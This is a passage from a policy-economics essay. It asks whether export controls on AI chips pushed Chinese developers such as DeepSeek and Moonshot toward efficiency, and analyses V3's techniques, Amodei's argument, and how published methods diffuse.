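### The techniques and the H800's slow links

For language models, the H800 matches the H100 except that its links to other chips in the same server are slower. Nvidia cut their speed from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, below the older A100's 600, to comply with the controls. Some of DeepSeek's techniques make up for the slower links, while others would save money on any chip.

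V3's largest saving in training comes from its design, a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter for every token. In a mixture of experts, most of the parameters are in many small networks, the experts, and a selector sends each token to only a few of them. In each of 58 layers, V3 sends a token to eight of 256 experts, along with one more that processes every token. Using only some of its parameters for each token explains nearly all of the difference in compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

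A mixture-of-experts model is usually weaker than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so for equal quality it reduces computation by less than a factor of 671/37, or about 18. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that performed about as well as Meta's dense LLaMA2 7B with about 40% of the computation.

The method saves compute on any chip, but slow links make it harder to use. Because the experts are on different chips, nearly every token has to move between chips in every layer. Epoch AI calculated that if all this traffic used the network between servers, sending the tokens to their experts would take 11 days over the whole run. Returning the results, and then doing both steps again for the corrections that follow each prediction, would push the total past the 55 days that the run took. The design therefore suited the H800 badly,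 and DeepSeek had to find ways to make it work.

One remedy was to send data while the chips were calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling program, DualPipe, divides the training text into small batches, so that a chip can work on one batch while another batch's data is in transit. A training step took about 20 seconds, of which the chips spent about two waiting for work. But overlapping the two tasks meant that up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip managed communication instead of doing the model's arithmetic. Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects, also describes communication code that DeepSeek wrote to make up for the H800's slower links. The engineers also avoided splitting individual calculations among the chips in a server, a common practice that needs fast links.

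DeepSeek also limited the number of servers each token is sent to. Each server holds eight chips. A chip can send about 200 gigabytes per second to other chips in its server, but only about 50 over the network between servers. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, it would have to cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek put its experts in eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to use experts in no more than four of them. The token crosses the network once for each server, and the faster internal links then carry it to the chips that hold its experts.

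DeepSeek-V3's limit on how many servers each token is sent to would be at least as useful without the export controls, so it should not be read as a response to them. The limit helps because the links inside a server are faster than the network between servers, by about four to one with H800s. With H100s, the ratio would be about nine to one.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves time and memory because Nvidia's chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the numbers take up half the space. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding can introduce large errors. DeepSeek limited these errors by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value could distort only its own block, and by adding up the results at higher precision. In the trial runs, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25%. Zhao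 and colleagues say that no earlier large open model had used the method for training. Using 8-bit numbers also halves the data sent to the experts, which helps on an H800, but the savings in arithmetic and memory are the same on an H100.

Multi-head latent attention mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. While writing an answer, a model stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process them all again. DeepSeek compresses this data. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. A server can then handle many more users at once. The compression requires extra arithmetic, which is a reasonable trade on an H800, which calculates quickly, but a worse one on an H20, which has fast memory but slow arithmetic. If the controls had shaped this technique, one would expect it to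 save arithmetic by using more memory.

Much of this was already in DeepSeek-V2, which the company released in May 2024.

| Technique | Main saving | Does it make up for the slower links? | In V2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic in training and use | No, it needs more communication | Yes |
| Latent attention | Memory in use | No | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Time and memory in training | Partly | No |
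| Overlapping communication with calculation | Waiting time | Yes, though it would help on any chip | DualPipe was new in V3 |
| Limited routing | Traffic between servers | Hardly | In an earlier form |

Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, also trace latent attention to V2.

Overlapping communication with computation, DeepSeek's most direct response to the slower links, keeps the chips from standing idle but doesn't reduce the number of operations. With H100s, DeepSeek would still have needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though probably in fewer chip-hours. Nobody has measured the difference by training V3 on H100s. Still, the restriction on links explains some of DeepSeek's engineering but very little of the gap between V3 and Llama.

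Most of V3's methods also came from outside DeepSeek. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 17 innovations in V3's pre-training, five of which DeepSeek had developed. He thinks even that share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work.

### R1 and the reaction of January 2025

V3 impressed specialists in December, but the public reaction came a month later, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's assistant reached the top of Apple's App Store. The assistant set off what Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes as a global sell-off in technology stocks, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. SemiAnalysis noted that people had worried a month earlier that more compute no longer improved models, and now worried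 that algorithms were improving too fast. Both were supposedly bad for Nvidia.

Most of the efficiency that made R1 famous was already in V3, and turning V3 into R1 added little to the training cost. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning this required cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000 on 512 H800s, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*. At $2 per chip-hour, that would be about 12 days of training. The $294,000 does not include the cost of training V3.

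Many people also overestimated how much cheaper R1 was to run than OpenAI's o1, because they compared the models' prices. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI thinks most of this 27-fold difference came from OpenAI's profit margins, since DeepSeek was selling at close to cost.

### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

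Amodei wrote his essay in response to this reaction. He praised DeepSeek's engineering but argued that V3 was in line with the trend of falling costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling about fourfold a year. He said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was still noticeably better than V3, although Anthropic had trained it seven to ten months earlier. He counted V3's lower quality as another factor of two, so a year of normal progress would make a model like V3 about eight times cheaper than its American predecessors. He thought V3's actual saving was no larger than that.

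Amodei's calculation slightly favors his own argument because it uses a full year of progress instead of seven to ten months. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in seven to ten months. Doubling that because V3 is the weaker model gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3 was on trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost between about $25 million and $35 million, which fits "a few tens of millions". If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was somewhat ahead of the trend. Amodei declined to give the exact amount, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is right.

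GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, offers a comparison that doesn't depend on Anthropic's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6.4 times the compute used for V3, which came out 21 months later. Over that time, the compute needed to train an equally good model would fall by a factor of about 7 with threefold yearly progress, or 11 with fourfold. Since V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, the comparison supports Amodei.

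Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, V3 looks far ahead of the trend. It matched Llama with 11.5 times less compute only five months later, while fourfold yearly progress predicts a saving of 1.8 times. This is probably because Llama was unusually inefficient for its time. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that Llama's design was two generations behind the best international models in training efficiency and running costs. But Meta had published how it built Llama, and the leading closed companies had not done the same for their models, so outsiders could compare V3 properly only with a model that made it look like a breakthrough.

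Epoch AI, which has less of a stake than Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in January 2025, guessing that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind the American frontier in efficiency. In the lag formula, that is a delay *d* of half a year and no private gain *k*. V3's efficiency would then have helped DeepSeek follow the leaders without offsetting any of its compute shortage. If DeepSeek also trained V3 on outputs from American models, a question Amodei leaves aside, DeepSeek's own contribution would be even smaller.

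Amodei also argues that cheaper training makes chips more valuable, because companies spend whatever they save on a more capable model. The developer with more chips therefore stays ahead even if everyone uses the same methods. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, and wrote that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. By the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, so the controls had not kept it below Amodei's threshold, though each Chinese developer had only a fraction of that total.

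Amodei was defending controls he had publicly supported, but his argument about the trend is sound because the comparison with GPT-4 supports it.

### Did scarcity produce V3?

The controls may still have had an influence even though DeepSeek-V3's efficiency was on trend. Without pressure to economise, a company might have fallen further behind. When an interviewer asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang, about raising capital in 2024, he replied, "Money has never been the problem for us", and said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. He also said that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models out of limited resources.

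The engineers' paper supports him on the shortage. Zhao and colleagues designed the network linking V3's chips to support up to 16,384 of them, but connected just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't say whether they mean American rules, Chinese ones or both. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. He relied on the estimate of 50,000 chips. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless many of those chips were H20s that had not yet arrived, or were being used for High-Flyer's trading and other work.

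A shortage of compute could plausibly lead to more efficient models. Epoch AI suggests that a developer with little compute has reason to gamble on unusual designs that might save a lot of it. A company planning a much larger run loses more if such a gamble fails, so it may prefer methods it knows will work. DeepSeek's choice of a mixture of many small experts fits the description of such a gamble.

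Liang seems to hold a version of this view. In May 2026, DeepSeek completed its first outside fundraising, and a purported transcript of the investor meeting later circulated online. In a translation published in the newsletter The Low Down, he says that American companies do not develop the ability to cut costs because they don't have to. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes in which he attributes every Chinese disadvantage in talent, models and applications to a lack of compute. DeepSeek had not confirmed either document when these reports appeared.

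Other statements Liang made in 2024 count against the scarcity explanation. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best international ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this disadvantage to model design and training and half to the use of data, and said DeepSeek was trying to close the gap. So after almost two years of controls, he thought Chinese methods were less efficient than foreign ones. He also gave a different account of how latent attention began, saying that a young researcher had looked at how earlier designs developed and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months making work.

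Chip scarcity may have been necessary for V3, but it was not enough, since the controls applied to every Chinese developer and few of the others responded as DeepSeek did. According to Liang's interviewer, most Chinese companies copied Llama's design. Liang said they lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. DeepSeek also had unusual advantages, including a rich owner with years of experience in running large computing systems for trading.

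Determining whether the chip shortage was necessary for V3's efficiency would require knowing what DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as it wanted, and evidence about V3 alone cannot show that. The next best evidence would be a comparison with developers that had plenty of chips, but American companies may have made the same efficiency gains earlier and kept them secret. V3 is also famous because it succeeded, so a fair test would have to include developers that faced the same shortage and produced nothing remarkable.

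V3 shows that a shortage of chips did not stop DeepSeek from inventing useful methods, and Barnett's wider results suggest that this was not an exception. He estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and found that researchers limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China. His estimates include only the experiments published with each innovation, so they miss failed attempts and later tests at large scale. Those later tests may matter, because Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods show their full benefit only in large runs.

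### The H800 as a test of the controls

V3 is weak evidence about the controls as they have stood since 2023, whatever caused its efficiency, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800 for about a year, until October 2023. Allen told the House science committee that, according to former officials he had spoken to, it was clear to people in the government by December 2022 that the first rule was weak. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year before BIS closed the gap, and Allen said they included an enormous number of A800s and H800s.

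V3 is therefore evidence only about the first rule, which failed to prevent a strong model and had been replaced by BIS more than a year before V3 appeared. V3 doesn't show what a developer could do if it had to rely on H20s, smuggled chips or Huawei's Ascends instead of a stock of H800s.

Amodei goes further and treats DeepSeek's mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, because without them the company would have had only H100s. But the mixture shows only that the controls made DeepSeek's chips worse or harder to get, and V3 shows that this mattered little for a training run of its size.

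Banning the H800 from the beginning might not have prevented V3. High-Flyer had already bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other companies in China owned that many. An A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a fifth of that speed, 10,000 of them would complete V3's arithmetic in about two months, roughly as long as the real run took. A run the size of Grok 4's would take the same chips 25 years.

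## Whether scarcity produces more efficiency than abundance

The argument that the controls backfire depends on developers with few chips generally finding savings that they would otherwise have missed. One model, DeepSeek-V3, is not enough to show this. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, an anonymous blog post (insufferable.dev, 2026), gives the popular version of the argument, that limits on advanced chips forced Chinese developers to put efficiency first. The underlying idea, induced innovation, goes back to the economist John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932).

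People who apply this idea to AI often run three claims together:

1. **Scarcity redirects research.** Developers with few chips put more of their effort into saving compute.
2. **Scarcity increases total progress.** Their methods improve faster than they would have with plenty of chips.
3. **The gain offsets the shortage.** The extra progress is worth at least as much as the missing chips.

The first can be true while the other two are false. A company might move half its researchers from improving a model's reasoning to making the model cheaper to run. It would then invent more ways to save compute without making more progress overall.

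Even if scarcity speeds up algorithmic progress, the gain might not make up for the lost compute. Suppose the controls widen the compute gap from threefold to tenfold, and scarcity raises the follower's algorithmic progress from threefold to fourfold a year. To offset the controls, the follower's methods must become 3.3 times as efficient as they would have been without scarcity. They gain a third each year relative to that baseline, so this takes more than four years, and it works only if the leader copies none of them.

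The British cotton industry faced a comparable shortage during the American Civil War, when mills lost most of their American cotton and had to turn to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and spin. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) uses British patent records to show that inventors responded with machines suited to Indian cotton. This is good evidence that a shortage redirects invention, because the war caused the shortage independently of what inventors were doing. Even so, the shortage forced many Lancashire mills to close.

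An inventor could design a better cotton-cleaning machine without using much cotton, but AI researchers need chips to find out whether a new method works. This difference matters for the comparison because a chip shortage gives researchers a stronger reason to innovate while also limiting the experiments they can run.

### Efficiency methods since DeepSeek-V3

Much of DeepSeek's later work concerns attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

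*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a change that reduces the computation attention requires. A small component scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 60 in a text of 128,000 tokens. The scoring component still processes every pair of tokens, but it does far less arithmetic for each pair than the main attention step. DeepSeek added the method to an existing model by training that model on another 946 billion tokens, and the result performed about as well as the model it replaced.

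*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two further kinds of attention, which V4 uses in different layers. One merges the stored data for neighbouring tokens into fewer entries and then selects among them, much as V3.2 does. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and uses all the entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model does 27% as much arithmetic per new token as V3.2 and stores 10% as much data, even though it uses more parameters per token.

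V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, saves more memory by letting several layers share the same stored data and keeping most of it as 4-bit numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model stores 890 bytes per token for its attention over the whole text. A conversation of a million tokens therefore takes about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes at V3's rate. Only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers process most of the user's text, which nearly halves the work of reading it.

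Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses a different method called Kimi Delta Attention. A layer using this method keeps a fixed-size summary instead of storing data for every token. For each new token, it checks what the summary already contains and adds only the difference, while older information fades. Moonshot is not the only source of evidence for the method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on another developer's model, reports tests on networks of 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which the method scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than an earlier method of the same type.

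K3 is also a very sparse mixture of experts. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), and sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that many of K3's new components are more efficient versions of existing ones.

Both companies also adopted Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training that outside researchers introduced in 2024. At the scale of a billion parameters, Muon reaches the same accuracy as the standard rule with about 52% of the compute, according to *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026). Moonshot then used it to train a model with a trillion parameters, which was risky because a method that works in small runs can fail in large ones.

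This record supports the claim that Chinese developers put a lot of research into saving compute, but it does not show that they would have done less of this research with more chips.

### Were the gains unusually large?

Moonshot says on its product site that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as how much improvement the company gets from a given amount of compute.

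Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in a year is slightly below the older estimate of threefold yearly progress in pre-training, and well below Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold for all stages of training. The measures may differ, and Moonshot's figure may leave out gains from reinforcement learning. But if scarcity had made Moonshot much more inventive than the industry as a whole, its gain would probably have been larger.

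DeepSeek has a stronger case. Its engineers report that V4.1-Flash, before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, was about as good as the larger V4 model at the same stage. At six operations per active parameter per token, the two pre-training runs compare as follows:

- **V4-Pro:** 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- **V4.1-Flash:** 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Within a few months, DeepSeek matched its earlier model with less than half the compute, which is faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress. However, this compares only one pair of models, on tests that DeepSeek ran itself. DeepSeek also partly credits better training data, which a company with plenty of chips has just as much reason to improve.

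More efficient attention mostly saves money when a model processes long texts. It lowers the cost of running the model and of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate long attempts at problems. It saves much less on teaching the model facts in pre-training, where the texts are mostly shorter. A tenfold saving in stored data therefore cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of training compute.

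A model that does less work per token can also lose some of the saving by writing more tokens. DeepSeek compared V3.2-Speciale, a version that it allowed to reason at greater length, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| Test | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.0%, 23,000 tokens | 95.0%, 15,000 tokens |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5%, 45,000 tokens | 83.3%, 18,000 tokens |
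| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.7%, 27,000 tokens | 90.7%, 13,000 tokens |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2701, 77,000 tokens | 2708, 22,000 tokens |

DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini scored about the same, but DeepSeek's wrote 1.5 to 3.5 times as many tokens per answer. By that measure, Gemini was more efficient, even though Google has more chips. Google does not publish Gemini's size, so nobody outside the company can tell which model used less computation.

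### Whack-a-Chip

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), published a month before DeepSeek released V3, argued that better software was defeating controls on hardware. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent that outperformed other leading open models on several tests. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on H20s, the weakened chips that Nvidia could then legally sell to China.

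Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for signs of the hardware in Tencent's training code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that older Nvidia chips do not support, and a way of moving data directly between chips that Nvidia enables only on its data centre products. This suggests that Tencent used fairly recent data centre chips, but the code doesn't show whether they were H20s or H100s, so the claim that they were H20s depends on Tencent's own statement.

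If the statement is true, the case shows that a developer could train a good model on the chips that the rules allowed in 2024. It is weaker evidence that efficiency made up for not having better chips. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but the H20 does 16-bit arithmetic at only 15% of the H100's rate. If both chips ran at 40% of their peak rate, training Hunyuan-Large, which uses 52 billion parameters per token, would take about 1.5 million chip-hours per trillion tokens on H20s and 220,000 on H100s.

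The techniques in the paper do not remove this disadvantage, because they work on both chips. Google introduced the number format, and Microsoft wrote the software that Tencent used to divide the model among its chips. Tencent needed these tools, but its American competitors had them too, so they add nothing to the private gain *k* in the lag formula.

The paper's comparison with American universities is more useful. University researchers are also short of chips, for reasons unrelated to export controls, and Gupta and colleagues note that they too respond by finding ways to save compute. This supports the claim that scarcity redirects research. But universities have not trained models that match the frontier, so their savings have not offset the shortage.

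### Why developers with more chips may innovate more

A developer with few chips can test fewer ideas, and some methods show their value only in large runs. Epoch AI therefore thinks developers with plenty of compute are more likely to find new methods quickly. It notes that modern transformer-based language models, the study of how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

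This history suggests but does not show that chips were the cause. Google and OpenAI also had more money and could hire many of the best researchers. Barnett estimates that researchers with eight H100s could have developed about half of the innovations he studied, which suggests that talent matters a great deal for early experiments. Chips matter more when a company must choose which of many promising ideas to use in an expensive training run.

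Large developers also have strong reasons to save compute, because even a company with many chips runs short if it has many uses for them. By Epoch AI's figures, a method that halved the cost of serving users would have saved OpenAI about $900 million in 2024. The company could also have used the freed chips for research or to serve more customers.

Some models from OpenAI and Google now compete on cost per task as well as on ability, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), an article by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026). If saving compute required a shortage, Chinese developers should have kept a clear advantage on cost.

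Part of the case for scarcity is that developers with small budgets are more willing to gamble on unusual designs. But a failed run may use up a larger share of a small company's resources, even though it costs a large company more money. MiniMax, for example, spent a larger share of its research compute on final training runs than OpenAI did, which left a smaller share for recovering from a mistake.

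DeepSeek's engineers call V4's design bold, but they also say that to reduce risk they kept many components they had already tested, which made the model relatively complex. They plan to find out which parts are essential. With more chips, they could probably have done more of that work before the main training run.

Competition may also make Chinese developers more efficient. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies that build their own models and compete fiercely. Such a company would want to offer a cheaper model even if it could buy all the chips it wanted. The export controls apply to all of these companies at once, so it is hard to separate the effect of the shortage from that of competition.

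### What Chinese developers say about compute

Chinese developers have mostly described the shortage as a disadvantage. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek says the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", and that the company plans to fix this with more pre-training compute. Pre-training its next model, V4-Pro, took about three times as much compute as pre-training V3, by the calculation above.

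DeepSeek also says that open models in general have had too little compute for the training that follows pre-training. It spent the equivalent of more than 10% of V3.2's pre-training cost on this stage and found that the model kept improving as it spent more. Qi likewise argues that more efficient designs reduce the cost of pre-training, but that developers still need large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, especially to train models that carry out long tasks on their own.

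Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. In unconfirmed remarks from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed the lack of compute but also said that abundance keeps American companies from learning to cut costs. He could consistently believe that scarcity taught DeepSeek to be careful and that the company would still be better off with more chips.

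Companies have an interest in making these statements, because emphasising a lack of chips can help them win investment or government help and excuse a weaker model. But DeepSeek's spending fits its statements, since it made its training runs larger when it could have used its better methods to shrink them.

Moonshot also seems to have used its efficiency savings to build a bigger model, as Amodei expects American companies to do with theirs. After K3's release, the company paused new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve more users, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Yet K3 was the largest open-weight model anyone had released, and Kimi recommends running it on systems of at least 64 closely linked chips. A developer designing mainly for scarce or poorly connected hardware would be unlikely to choose such a model.

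### The same laboratory with ten times the chips

Suppose DeepSeek had had the same researchers from 2023 onwards, but ten times as many chips and no restrictions on their quality. Whether it would have found its methods sooner, later, or at the same time probably depends on the method.

If DeepSeek's chips had had faster links, some of its engineering would have come later or not at all. But DeepSeek would not have lost much, because it would have had less need for the special communication code it wrote to cope with slow links. By V4, it had removed one of V3's hardware-saving measures, the limit on how many servers could process each token, and reorganised how the model divides its work among chips.

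Sparse attention would probably have come at about the same time with more chips. The computation ordinary attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much compute allows a text only about 3.2 times as long. Between V3.2 and V4, DeepSeek increased the maximum length about eightfold, from 128,000 tokens to a million, which would have multiplied the computation by about 64 with ordinary attention. Even a company with ten times the chips would have needed a better method to offer this length at a reasonable price.

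A lack of chips probably did not delay the final step either. The extra training that gave V3.2 its sparse attention took about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, not counting the attention computation itself. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could do that much arithmetic in three and a half days. More chips could have shortened the search for the method, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many failed attempts that search included.

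Very sparse models such as K3 would probably have come sooner with more compute. Moonshot says that choosing among 896 experts makes it harder to keep training stable, and that it had to develop new ways of balancing the work between them. A developer has to run large experiments to discover such problems and check that its solutions work.

This reasoning is weakest on motivation. With ten times the chips, DeepSeek's managers might have trained a larger conventional model and sold it at a higher price, and might never have let researchers try something unusual. Liang says latent attention began when a young researcher followed up an idea, which suggests that curiosity can be enough motivation. But a rich company can discourage curiosity when it already has a product that sells.

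Scarcity probably redirects research, though its effect on attention methods seems modest. The claim that it produces more total progress lacks good support, and Moonshot's yearly gain of 2.5-fold is slight evidence against it. For general-purpose frontier models, efficiency gains do not seem to offset the shortage, because DeepSeek attributes its remaining weaknesses to a lack of training compute.

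### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct evidence would be the dates on which American companies developed similar methods, but the companies keep those records secret. If OpenAI or Google was already using this kind of sparse attention in 2024, scarcity was not necessary to produce it. The case for scarcity would be much stronger if they adopted it only after DeepSeek published it.

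Researchers could instead compare Chinese developers with one another. If scarcity speeds up progress, companies with fewer chips should cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability faster than companies with more chips, such as ByteDance. The comparison would have to include companies that gave up or released nothing.

The remote access rule of November 2026 may provide a better test. It affects companies that rent chips abroad much more than companies that own enough chips in China. If the companies that lost access improve their methods faster than the others in 2027, the shortage is a plausible cause. But American developers restricted distillation at almost the same time, so a researcher would need to know how much each company had relied on it.

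An experiment could avoid this problem. Gupta and colleagues propose that the US government train models on restricted hardware to learn what Chinese developers could achieve. One variation would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and measure how efficient their methods had become after a year. The experiment would have to be fairly large, because a small one would miss methods that help only at scale, and the teams with few chips would need a real reason to care about the result.

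## What happens when the efficiency gains are published

The last premise of the backfire argument is that inventors publish their efficiency gains, so everyone needs less compute. Chinese developers have published a great deal. How much this helps other people depends on what a developer releases and what those people want to do with it.

### What a release contains

Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, a technical report, and some of the code it uses to train and run models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists fast attention programs, a library for moving data between a model's experts, and tools for running many AI agents at once.

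The weights, which are the model's parameters, save an outsider the most work. A company with enough hardware can run the model, or train it further on its own data, without paying for pre-training. It can also distill the model more thoroughly than a closed one, because it can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word. The main obstacle with K3 is its size. Few small companies own the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends, so most would have to rent access from a company that does.

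A paper is more useful to developers that train their own models. It may lower the cost of every later training run, but they still need chips, data and engineers. Published code saves engineering time, especially for a developer whose chips are similar to the inventor's.

Moonshot did not release K3's training data. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the company described only how it collected the data, so nobody can rebuild K3 from what it released. This is a large omission if better data explains much of the recent progress in AI, as Anson Ho suspects.

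### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out who benefits when training becomes cheaper. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training, which depends on the price of chips and on the quality of its methods. An improvement has two effects:

- **The access effect.** Reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it.
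- **The performance effect.** The same spending buys a better model, so the developer with the most compute can go further than anyone has before.

The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

Suppose a leader trains with 500 units of compute, a follower with 50 and a small laboratory with 10. If a unit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the leader's run is about the size of Grok 4's. Someone then publishes a method that makes training three times as efficient, and all three adopt it.

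| | Leader | Follower | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Effective compute with the new method | 1,500 | 150 | 30 |
| A capability that used to take 20 units | Already reached | Already reached | Newly within reach |
| A capability that used to take 100 units | Already reached | Newly within reach | Out of reach |
| A capability that used to take 1,000 units | Newly within reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

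Publishing the new method helps every developer, but the leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold a year, a method that triples efficiency is worth ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years of ordinary progress, or about five months. The follower reaches today's frontier about five months sooner, but the frontier also moves ahead by an extra five months.

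If the follower had invented the method and kept it secret, the gain would have counted as *k* in the lag formula and cut the lag by those five months. Two premises of the backfire argument therefore conflict, because an efficiency gain can offset a Chinese developer's shortage only while American companies lack it, and publication gives it to them. The exception is a method that the leader already uses in secret. Publishing it does not set the follower back relative to the leader, and it still helps the small laboratory.

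Pilz and colleagues question the example's assumption that everyone benefits equally. Leading developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A leader can therefore combine its own unpublished methods with everything its rivals publish. Leaders have also increased their spending faster than other developers.

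Some methods favour the leader even after publication. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes innovations that help at any scale from those that help more in large training runs. If a method of the second kind gave the leader a fourfold gain and the follower a twofold one, a tenfold gap in effective compute would grow to twentyfold.

Smaller developers catch up on tasks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has added little since. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects models trained on modest budgets to approach the best ones across a wider range of tasks, because each additional dollar of training compute buys less improvement. This may already have happened in simple customer service. It is less evident at the frontier, where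 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising by about 14 points a year.

A published efficiency gain counts against the controls only to the extent that chip scarcity caused it. If chip shortages raised worldwide algorithmic progress from threefold to 3.3-fold a year, a generous assumption given the evidence so far, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall to a tenth in about 23 months instead of 25. The controls would therefore let a small laboratory reach that capability only about two months earlier.

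### Who uses Chinese methods

Developers that publish their work clearly borrow from one another. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use Muon, which neither of them invented, and the team behind AliceAI tested Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention on its own networks. It is much harder to find out what the leading American companies have adopted. Epoch AI points out that they still follow the academic literature and can copy open models especially easily, but they seldom say what they took.

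The anonymous blog insufferable.dev infers from prices that Anthropic and OpenAI copied DeepSeek's methods for storing less data per token. Both companies charge a reduced price for text that a model has already processed and stored. Anthropic cut this price by 60% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI cut it by 80% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Prices for new text also fell, by 20% and 60%. But at both companies, stored text went from a tenth of the price of new text to a twentieth, as one would expect if storage had become cheaper. This is still weak evidence that they copied DeepSeek, because either company could have found a similar method itself or accepted a smaller profit. The blog also credits V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in the same month as the post, so the American companies would have had a few weeks at most to copy it. They had much longer to study DeepSeek's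 earlier methods.

### Chinese models in American products

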